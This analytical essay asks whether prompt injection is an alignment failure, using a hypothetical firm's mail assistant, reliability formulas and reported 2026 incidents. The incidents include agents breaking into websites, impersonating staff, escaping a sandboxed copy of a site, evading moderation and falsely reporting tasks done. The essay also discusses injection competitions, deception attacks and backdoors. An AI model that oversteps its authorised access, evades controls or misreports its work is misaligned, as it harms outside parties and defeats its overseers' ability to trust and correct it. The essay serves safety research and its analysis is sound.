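Suppose Dana's firm is trying out two assistants, and each leaks the payroll file. The first forwards it to an outside address after reading a planted email. The second receives no hostile content. Dana asks it to get a quote from an insurance broker, who needs to know how many people the firm employs and what it pays them in total. The assistant attaches the whole payroll file, with every colleague's name, salary and bank details, because that answers the broker's questions in one step.

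| | Leak after a planted email | Leak with no attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be at fault | The thief, the developer and the firm | The developer and the firm |
| What went wrong | The assistant took up a stranger's task | The assistant disclosed more than its task needed |
| When it may recur | When another hostile message arrives | When confidential data would make another task quicker |
| Remedy aimed at the cause | Train it on more kinds of attack, and stop strangers' text from starting new tasks | Train it to disclose only what a task needs, and give it narrower access to files |

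The first leak shows a weakness in how the assistant treats text from strangers, but it doesn't show that the assistant is careless with salaries when no one is attacking it. The second leak does show that carelessness, though we can't tell from it how the assistant would respond to an attacker. Retraining the second assistant on thousands of hostile emails might not fix its fault, because nothing in its inputs was hostile.

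In a real investigation, the firm might not know which kind of leak it had. It could repeat the first assistant's task many times with the planted email removed. If the file never leaves the firm in 1,000 such runs, the firm can be 95% confident that the task's leak rate without the email is below 0.3%. It could then put the email back, vary its wording, and measure how often the assistant leaks the file. For the second assistant, it would repeat the insurance request and try other requests where a full file would be convenient, such as an accountant's question about average pay.

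Asking the assistants what happened would be less reliable than checking the logs. *Agents of Chaos* describes two weeks in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. Its eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people who were not their owners or disclosed sensitive information. In several cases, agents also reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. The researchers chose the cases to illustrate failures, so the cases do not show how common such reports are.

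Software that required Dana's approval before any payroll data left the firm would have prevented both leaks, whether a thief or a quote had prompted the email. But this control protects only the payroll file. The first assistant might still delete a calendar on a stranger's orders, and the second might still send the broker some other confidential document.

Leaks without an attacker could also be more frequent. If the second assistant handles 25,000 tasks a year and discloses too much in one of every 100,000, that is 0.25 leaks a year, about twice the 0.12 calculated earlier for an assistant that meets 24 hostile messages. These figures are invented, and the rate for the attacked assistant is much less stable, because Dana's workload changes slowly, while a thief who learns that an assistant can be tricked can send hundreds of messages the next day.

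### What a provoked failure reveals

The two leaks support another objection, which is partly right, that a failure under manipulation reveals little about what an agent does when nobody provokes it. If the first assistant never leaks the file in 1,000 runs without the email, nobody should describe it as one that discloses salaries.

What else the failure reveals depends on the kind of manipulation that worked. Some hostile content succeeds by posing as the user's own command, and an agent fooled this way may not make a similar mistake when nobody is attacking it. Other attacks use pressures that honest people also apply, such as a deadline, a claim that someone has already approved the request, or repeated asking. An assistant that releases a file because a thief claims to be in a hurry will probably also release one too quickly when a real colleague is in a hurry, so the weakness matters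 even without an attacker.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* offers some indirect evidence on how well behaviour under artificial conditions predicts behaviour in use. It describes a study of whether models respect warnings. Models that often reasoned about the test itself, called "metagaming", respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made those models look worse than they were. Even so, models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. If the same holds for planted emails, failures under attack would be a poor measure of exactly how often an agent fails on ordinary days, but would still help in comparing two agents. This is a guess, because the study was about warnings.

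The objection also assumes that only an agent's unprovoked behaviour counts. For an assistant that reads strangers' mail, dealing with provocation is part of the job, and Dana loses the payroll file whether or not an attacker provoked the failure. The objection does rule out treating a test with attackers as a complete examination, because an agent could resist every planted email and still do harm when nobody has attacked it.

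### The Trajectory Labs test

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, ran an experiment in which agents misbehaved without any outside attacker. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, the company wanted to see whether agents with an impossible task would take unauthorised actions. It told them to get the official answers to certain problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, but the problems did not exist. It also repeatedly instructed the agents never to stop or give up.

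Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events that month in which agents from the experiment probed its site and impersonated staff. The agents did not access any private data. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI had not independently verified this. In Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, Trajectory Labs says it never asked the agents to break in or impersonate anyone, but admits that it did not have Epoch AI's permission beforehand and needed more safeguards.

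This resembles the leak to the insurance broker more than the theft. The agents were pursuing the task their principal gave them, by means it had not authorised, and there was no hostile message to filter out. Trajectory Labs could say that its own instructions drove them to do this. That would affect how much blame the company deserves, and it has accepted some, but it would be a weak excuse for the agents' behaviour because impossible tasks are an ordinary part of office work. For example, Dana could easily ask for the minutes of a meeting that never took place. The constant order to keep going is less ordinary, so the test can't show how often an office agent would behave this way.

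After the first event, the two organisations moved the experiment to a local copy of the website. TecnoAndroid reports that some agents worked out that they were on a copy and found their way back to the real site. The new set-up had closed one route without changing what the agents were trying to do. (Epoch AI later agreed to further experiments, knowing that the agents would have internet access.)

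### How developers have explained real failures

When a stranger's text redirects an agent, developers usually describe both the attack and the weakness it used. Google DeepMind, quoted by The Hacker News, wrote that models "sometimes struggle to differentiate between genuine user instructions and manipulative commands". The failure can recur because that weakness will still be there for the next attacker. OpenAI goes further when the text comes from another agent. It lists carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents among the alignment failures it tests for, so it counts obeying them as the model's failure even though somebody else made the request.

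Most of the well-known failures of 2026 involved no outside attacker, but developers could often point to a badly designed test instead. The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* covers a test in May by Irregular, which evaluates the cybersecurity skills of AI models. Gemini got into three companies' systems using passwords it had guessed or found in public. Google's Heather Adkins said that the model thought the sites were part of the test and that it stopped in all three cases. She added that the events "highlight the importance of training powerful AI models to act responsibly". Irregular's spokesperson spoke only about the company's own side, saying, "All known issues on our end were remedied and resolved weeks ago." Repairing the test prevents a repeat of the same accident, but it doesn't make Gemini better at checking whether a target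 is in scope, a problem that Adkins's remark about training at least addresses.

Meta said that its own incident involving Irregular did not include an escape from an isolated test environment or a sophisticated cyberattack. This is relevant to how capable the model was, but it has little bearing on whether the model should have done what it did, because an action can be wrong even when it is easy.

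In July, Anthropic reported on three cases in which Claude models reached real systems and described them as closer to operational failure than to misalignment, according to MINT's *Agents and AI Security* (2026). Tim Hua disputed that description on LessWrong the same day. In August, Anthropic changed its explanation, naming an operational security failure and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm while pursuing a narrow task.

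The first explanation had a real basis. According to MINT, the evaluation told Claude that it had no internet access but connected it to the live internet, and gave a fictional target the same name as a real website. A model that attacked the real site could have been acting on false information from its principal. That is a better excuse than most victims of a planted email have, because an agent has more reason to trust its principal than to trust a stranger. But if motivated reasoning helped the model keep believing that its target was fictional, the false information explains only part of what it did. Similarly, when Dana's assistant accepts the supplier's new bank account, the false note and the assistant's readiness to believe it both contribute to the mistake.

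AISI's account of its July incident is more useful than most because it details the test conditions without treating them as an excuse. AISI's *Incident Report* says that it tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Infosecurity Magazine lists several contributing factors, including nearly impossible tasks and no specific instruction against social engineering. AISI could not yet tell when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world. It concluded that "the behavior was possible, sustained, and new; that alone warrants attention." The 8% rate would not carry over to a product with its filters on, but the conditions alone cannot explain the behaviour, since most runs under them had no incident.

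SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* reports that OpenAI agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months while evading the wiki's moderation, and that OpenAI called this a misalignment incident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, praises parts of the plan of action in OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack but complains that OpenAI thinks the problem is "mostly prosaic". He also points out that the report contains almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words. Without that reasoning, outsiders will find it hard to judge how much of the failure came from weak safeguards and how much from the agents.

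How people explain a failure affects what they repair. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) stresses that in three of these incidents "no one had specifically authorized those actions". That is also true of both of Dana's leaks, but it leaves open whether the firm should change the agent, its permissions or who can write to it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent incidents like the Hugging Face attack as agents become more capable. The agents that found their way back to Epoch AI's real website give that view a little support, although Trajectory Labs admits it had not used all the controls it should have.

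## Is resistance to manipulation part of having reliable goals?

If the thief's email does not excuse the leak, the leak counts against Dana's assistant. The third step of the argument treats the leak as a failure of goal reliability, which is how dependably the assistant serves Dana's goals across everything it reads. Someone could agree that the assistant is unreliable but object to the word "goal", arguing that it was trying to help Dana all along and made a mistake about an email.

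### Ordinary and hostile inputs in one average

Take an input to be everything an agent reads for one task. Let *q* be the share of inputs that contain hostile content, *r_b* the agent's success rate on benign inputs, and *r_h* its success rate on hostile ones. Its goal reliability is the average

*R* = (1 − *q*) × *r_b* + *q* × *r_h*

An agent succeeds on a hostile input only if it finishes its principal's task and does not do the attacker's. Counting only finished tasks would hide most hijacks. In one test by He and colleagues, an automated attacker hijacked the undefended Qwen3.6-27B in 28 of 40 tasks, yet the model completed the user's task in 39, so it must have done both the user's task and the attacker's in at least 27.

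Suppose an agent succeeds on 99.9% of benign inputs and 95% of hostile ones. The table shows how it would fail over a million inputs.

| Hostile share of inputs | Failures on benign inputs | Failures on hostile inputs | Hostile share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008% | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 50 | 5% |
| 2% | 980 | 1,000 | 51% |
| 10% | 900 | 5,000 | 85% |

The top row uses the rate of injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web, assuming one page per task. The bottom row is close to the share Keane found on Moltbook. The agent is the same in every row, but a developer who wanted fewer failures should work on ordinary mistakes in the top row's conditions and on resistance to manipulation in the bottom row's.

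The table gives every failure equal weight. If a failure on a hostile input did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, hostile inputs would account for about 83% of the harm in the second row, though they cause only 5% of the failures there. A stolen payroll file could easily do more than 100 times as much harm as a missed delivery date.

Under this definition, resistance to manipulation is part of goal reliability for any agent that encounters any hostile content, because the average includes *r_h*. But this follows from averaging over every input, and it doesn't show that an agent with a low *r_h* has something wrong with its goals.

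### The worst message an attacker can find

The average also treats *q* and *r_h* as fixed. A persistent attacker changes both, by sending more messages and by choosing the ones that work. For someone with such an enemy, a better measure is the agent's success rate on the worst input the attacker can reach. Let *A* be the set of inputs that the attacker can write and deliver with the knowledge, access and money they have, and *r*(*x*) the agent's success rate on input *x*. Then

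*R*worst = the lowest *r*(*x*) for any *x* in *A*

Suppose there are 20 kinds of pretext, and Dana's assistant always withstands 19 of them and always falls for the other. If attackers chose at random, *r_h* would be 95%. An attacker who tried each pretext in turn would find the pretext that works within 20 emails, and every later email that used it would succeed. *R*worst is zero, although the average may still be above 99%. If the successful pretext required control of Tom's account, however, it would lie outside *A* for most attackers, and *R*worst against them would be 100%.

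In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, more than 91% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro failed, but participants still beat it at least once in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Participants did not seem to be running out of attacks that worked, although some of the growth came from people reusing a successful template.

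The average case should still count alongside the worst case. A user nobody has targeted faces something closer to the average. And if the worst message that could reach an assistant can only make it send someone meeting minutes, the firm may reasonably care more about the assistant's ordinary mistakes.

### The case for calling it alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. An older field studies adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a neural network fail. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) connected the two fields by asking whether models stay aligned on worst-case inputs. They gave two reasons for studying such inputs. First, real attackers exist, including third parties who plant text for an email assistant to read. Second, worst-case inputs show how badly a system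 can behave, just as engineers might test a self-driving car in situations no attacker would ever stage.

In experiments on models that are now very old, they tried to make chatbots produce toxic words. Against Vicuna, which was trained to prevent this, the better of two published text attacks succeeded 8% of the time when the planted text followed the question. It succeeded 61% of the time against LLaMA, a related model without that training. Vicuna's low rate is poor evidence that it was robust, because the attacks also failed to find successful inputs in test cases where the researchers knew one existed. Any estimate of *r_h* has the same problem, since weak attacks make an agent look more reliable than it is.

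Carlini and colleagues also gave a reason to care about single failures. If sufficiently advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, as some alignment researchers believe, an attack that made such a system misaligned even once would be devastating. This is a good argument for worst-case standards where one failure could be catastrophic. It has much less force for a mail assistant whose worst failure would be losing its owner's payroll file.

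Some alignment researchers now list prompt injection as an alignment failure without further discussion. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten such failures, including power seeking, flattery of the user's opinions, and "following an instruction smuggled into the data or tool output". On all ten, the leading method improved the trained model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

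This is evidence of how researchers use the word, but it is not an argument. Chen and colleagues chose failures that were widely studied and plausible in a deployed model, and did not require each one to involve goals. Their list also includes hallucination, meaning claims that a given source does not support, which an agent with perfect goals could still make. Success in training does not settle the question either, because training also reduces arithmetic mistakes. A more informative experiment would train a model only against injections and measure whether it also became less inclined to seek power or lie. If it did, that would suggest the failures have something in common.

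A better argument uses the definition in the essay *What is the alignment problem?*, which calls a system capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does that task as well as it could. Any failure is then a capability problem, an alignment problem or both. Dana's assistant summarised her mail on Monday without sending anything to a stranger, so it evidently could do the job. On Tuesday it didn't, so that day's leak looks like an alignment failure. One attraction of this definition is that nobody has to work out what the assistant was trying to do.

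The difficulty is the word "could". Monday's mail contained no hostile message, and the assistant may have been unable to tell the thief's email from a command of Dana's. He and his colleagues suggest that agents already have part of the ability. They expect that even a model without their training would often ignore the planted text and finish the task if a user pointed the text out and told it to ignore it. The untrained agent can apparently carry on with its task but does not reliably detect when it needs to. It is unclear whether that counts as a missing ability.

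*What is AI alignment?*, by the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact, acknowledges that competence failures and alignment failures are often very hard to tell apart, especially in language models. It also treats jailbreaks as several problems at once: the model disobeys its developer, the law fails to deter the attacker, and the damage is larger than it needed to be. The theft of Dana's payroll file fits the same description, so it can be called both an alignment failure and a security failure.

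### The case against

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines alignment more narrowly, calling an AI system aligned with a person H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He means this to describe the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he called the property "intent alignment".

Christiano gives the example of an assistant that buys apples because it believes its user likes them, when the user in fact prefers oranges. He counts the assistant as aligned because it is trying to do "what the user wants", whatever that turns out to be, even though it is wrong about what that is. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading of the phrase. On the *de re* reading, the assistant would have to pursue what the user actually wants, which is oranges, so it would not count as aligned.

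The false note about the supplier's bank account is a similar case. When Dana's assistant repeats the note in its summary, it is trying to tell her what happened but is mistaken. Better information would make it a better assistant but, on this definition, no more aligned.

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, also kept the two subjects apart. Their list of research problems puts resilience to adversaries and unusual events under "robustness". "Alignment" is for building models that represent human values and pursue them safely. An injection seems to belong under the first heading. Yet they admit an overlap. Suppose that developers train a neural network to score how well an outcome matches human values, then train an agent to get high scores. The agent has an incentive to find outcomes that the network scores too highly, much as an attacker looks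 for inputs that fool it. A system's stand-in for human values therefore has to be robust too. (Nicholas Carlini helped write both this paper and the later one that combined the subjects.)

In current work, the security view appears mostly in recommended remedies. Dziemian and colleagues found attack templates that worked across many models and tasks. They concluded that, besides training the models, developers need to design systems that limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling their plans. Their recommendation suggests an argument that injections have nothing to do with alignment, though they do not claim this themselves. Databases that ran visitors' text as commands had no goals to corrupt, and programmers fixed them as ordinary software flaws. If ordinary software can also protect the payroll file however the assistant behaves, the fault may lie in the system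 rather than in the assistant's goals.

This argument is flawed because the remedy for a failure doesn't show where the fault lay. If a treasurer embezzles money, the firm can prevent a repeat by requiring two signatures on every cheque, but the fault was still the treasurer's dishonesty.

Christiano concedes that a broader definition would be defensible, but he prefers the narrow one because the broad one includes problems that he thinks are much less urgent and probably need totally different techniques. Neither reason applies well to prompt injection today. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, ranks it first among the risks of applications built on language models. Developers also train against it with the same general methods they use against other alignment failures, such as rewarding a model for good behaviour. Christiano was writing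 four years before prompt injection had a name, so this is not a criticism of his choice, but his definition is a weak reason to leave prompt injection to others.

### Whose words did the assistant think they were?

Distinguishing redirection from deception seems to offer a compromise. Redirection would be an alignment failure because it changes whose goal the agent serves, while a deceived agent would be aligned but mistaken.

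This works only if a redirected agent correctly identifies whose instruction it is following. Ye and colleagues point out that two faults can produce the same behaviour. A model may misidentify the source of a passage, or it may identify the source correctly and obey anyway. Their measurements inside models show that text can register as the user's because it sounds like the user's, which supports the first explanation.

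In another of their experiments, planted text imitated a model's own reasoning and gave a justification for answering a harmful request. Plausible justifications succeeded 63% of the time, and absurd ones, such as a remark about the colour of the user's shirt, 60%. If the text worked by persuading the model, the absurd version should have done much worse. The result makes more sense if the model took the text for a conclusion it had already reached.

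If Dana's assistant makes the same kind of mistake, it forwards the payroll file because it thinks the thief's words are Dana's. On the *de dicto* reading, it is still trying to do what Dana wants. Much redirection would then be deception about who is speaking.

Some failures do not fit this account. In the summarising trials by Khodayari and colleagues, models sometimes warned about an injected instruction and still obeyed it. One assistant tested by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked for the user's agreement, then acted without it under pressure. And in the competition, attempts that promised rewards or threatened punishment succeeded 4.0% of the time, slightly more than the overall 3.2%. A threat gives an agent no reason to think that its user wrote the message. (This last figure is only suggestive. A language model labelled the strategies, and most attempts combined several.)

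An investigator could tell the cases apart by giving the agent the true facts and running the task again. Suppose Dana's assistant is told that the email came from a stranger and that Dana would object to the transfer. If it now leaves the payroll file alone, the first failure was a mistake, but if it still sends the file, ignorance doesn't explain the failure. The table applies this test to four versions of Dana's two cases, and compares Christiano's definition with the one based on whether the system does a task as well as it could.

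| What the assistant does | Would the truth stop it? | Judged by what it is trying to do | Judged by what it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards the file, taking the email for Dana's command | Yes | Aligned but mistaken | Misaligned if it could have told the difference |
| Forwards the file, knowing that Dana would object | No | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Repeats false bank details that it had no way to check | Yes | Aligned but mistaken | Aligned |
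| Repeats false bank details that it could easily have checked | Yes | Depends on why it did not check | Misaligned |

The last row is hard to judge using a definition based on motives. According to Christiano, an aligned system would also try to decide sensibly when to ask for clarification, weighing how much the decision matters, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be. It can try to do this and still get it wrong. But if an assistant never checks anything before it pays out large sums, it is hard to argue that it is trying to protect its principal's money. Christiano calls the definition extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear exactly how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system.

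He also makes an exception for very limited systems, which bears on the first row. It may mean little, he writes, to ask whether such an assistant is aligned with someone it cannot recognise or communicate with. Dana's assistant is far more capable than that, but it shares some of the weakness if any stranger can pass for Dana. In practice, it will then try to do what anyone who sounds like Dana wants, so Dana can't rely on it even if it is perfectly loyal.

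The best defence of the third step of the argument is that a principal needs an agent whose actions keep serving the principal's goals. An agent with good intentions doesn't meet that need if any well-worded email can get it to serve someone else's goals. This defence doesn't depend on how the dispute over "alignment" is resolved.

### What the tests measure

Most of the evidence on attack success rates concerns redirection. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that were related to the agent's task but that the user would clearly not want, such as adding a security hole to a program while fixing a bug. They left harmful actions that fit the user's task more closely for future work. An agent could therefore resist every attack in their competition and still pay an invoice into a thief's account, because its user asked it to pay invoices.

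The action check that He and colleagues teach their agents has the same scope. It lets the agents take facts from outside text, so their low attack success rates are weak evidence that they can resist deception.

Attacks closer to deception have succeeded much more often in experiments. For example, rewriting a paper's presentation to please an AI reviewer worked in about three-quarters of attempts, and forged permission fooled an email assistant in nearly every scenario. These rates can't be compared directly with the competition's because the models and tests differ too much. Deception is also harder to score, because the right response to a doubtful claim is often to report it with a warning, and testers have to decide how strong that warning should be.

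A single *r_h* can hide this difference. In a hypothetical case, half of an agent's hostile inputs try to redirect it and half try to deceive it. The agent withstands 99.8% of the redirection attempts and 70% of the deception attempts, so its overall success rate on hostile inputs is 84.9%. A developer who tested only for redirection would report 99.8%. A buyer comparing published attack success rates would have the same problem.

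A low rate of redirection is fairly direct evidence that strangers cannot easily replace the principal's task with their own. A low rate of deception is weaker evidence about the agent's goals, because it depends more on what the agent knows, what it can look up and how sceptical it is. If Dana's assistant gained access to the supplier's verified account details, it would fall for fewer false notes even though its goals had not changed.

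### Resistant agents with bad goals

An agent that resists manipulation is hard for outsiders to redirect, but it may have been doing the wrong thing to begin with. Suppose the developer of a shopping assistant secretly trains it to favour one chain of shops. Rival shops fill their pages with hidden text to win its recommendation, and the assistant ignores all of it. It would score perfectly on a test of prompt injection while cheating its user. Its resistance would even make matters worse, because nothing on an honest rival's page would change its recommendation.

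The formula for *R* would expose this agent only if the tester judged its success on benign inputs by what the user wanted. A test containing only attacks would miss the problem.

A fault of this kind can also stay hidden. Hendrycks and colleagues describe backdoors, which attackers insert into a model during training. The model then behaves correctly in almost all circumstances but misbehaves when it encounters a trigger the attacker chose. An agent with a backdoor might withstand thousands of ordinary injections, and its test results would look the same as a sound agent's unless a tester happened to find the trigger.

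Claude models are a milder, real example. They had the lowest attack success rates in the competition, yet Anthropic has since named two alignment problems among the causes of incidents in its own security tests. The two findings may concern different versions of Claude, but they are still a reason to measure other failures separately, as Chen and colleagues did with a set of tests for each of their ten failures.

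Goal reliability is also relative to a principal. An AI assistant that helps a fraudster and ignores every plea and warning from the victims serves the fraudster very reliably, but nobody else would want it to be more reliable.

### Agents that nobody can correct

An agent can resist manipulation completely by ignoring everything outsiders tell it, but then it will also ignore people who are trying to correct it. Suppose Dana's assistant has accepted the false note and is about to pay the thief when the real supplier emails to say that the new account is not theirs. Although that email is untrusted, the assistant should act on it, at least by holding the payment and telling Dana.

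The earlier formula can include such messages. Let *c* be the share of inputs that contain a genuine correction, and *r_c* the agent's success rate on them:

*R* = (1 − *q* − *c*) × *r_b* + *q* × *r_h* + *c* × *r_c*

Suppose 0.1% of inputs are hostile and 1% contain a correction. If the agent starts ignoring all outside text, its success rate on hostile inputs might rise from 95% to 100%, which adds 0.005 percentage points to *R*. If its success rate on corrections falls from 99% to zero, *R* falls by 0.99 points, about 200 times as much. Ignoring outside text would be worthwhile only if hostile inputs were far more common or far more harmful than missed corrections.

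Corrections from the principal raise the same difficulty, because attackers can imitate them. In the experiments by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, some attacks included a forged message from the user, dated after the user's original restriction. The assistant had good reason to take such a message seriously, since people change their minds. An assistant that never accepted later changes would have resisted this attack, but its user would have been unable to change her instructions.

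A firm can avoid some of this by giving different sources different powers. The assistant could accept permission only through Dana's own chat window, but still let messages from anyone else make it more cautious, for example by pausing a payment to ask her. The real supplier's warning would then stop the payment, and a forged permission would have no effect. The drawback is that a troublemaker could delay genuine payments by sending false warnings. A delay usually does less harm than losing the money, though perhaps not for a supplier who is waiting to pay wages.

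Training can also make an agent less responsive to its own principal. A model trained with SecAlign, for example, flagged far fewer suspicious emails than the original model, although the user had asked for such warnings. Neither model obeyed any of the injections, so a test that counted only hijacks would have rated them equal. This result covers only one defence on one old model, but a developer who trains an agent to resist strangers should also check, after each round of training, that it still does what its principal asks and stops when told to.
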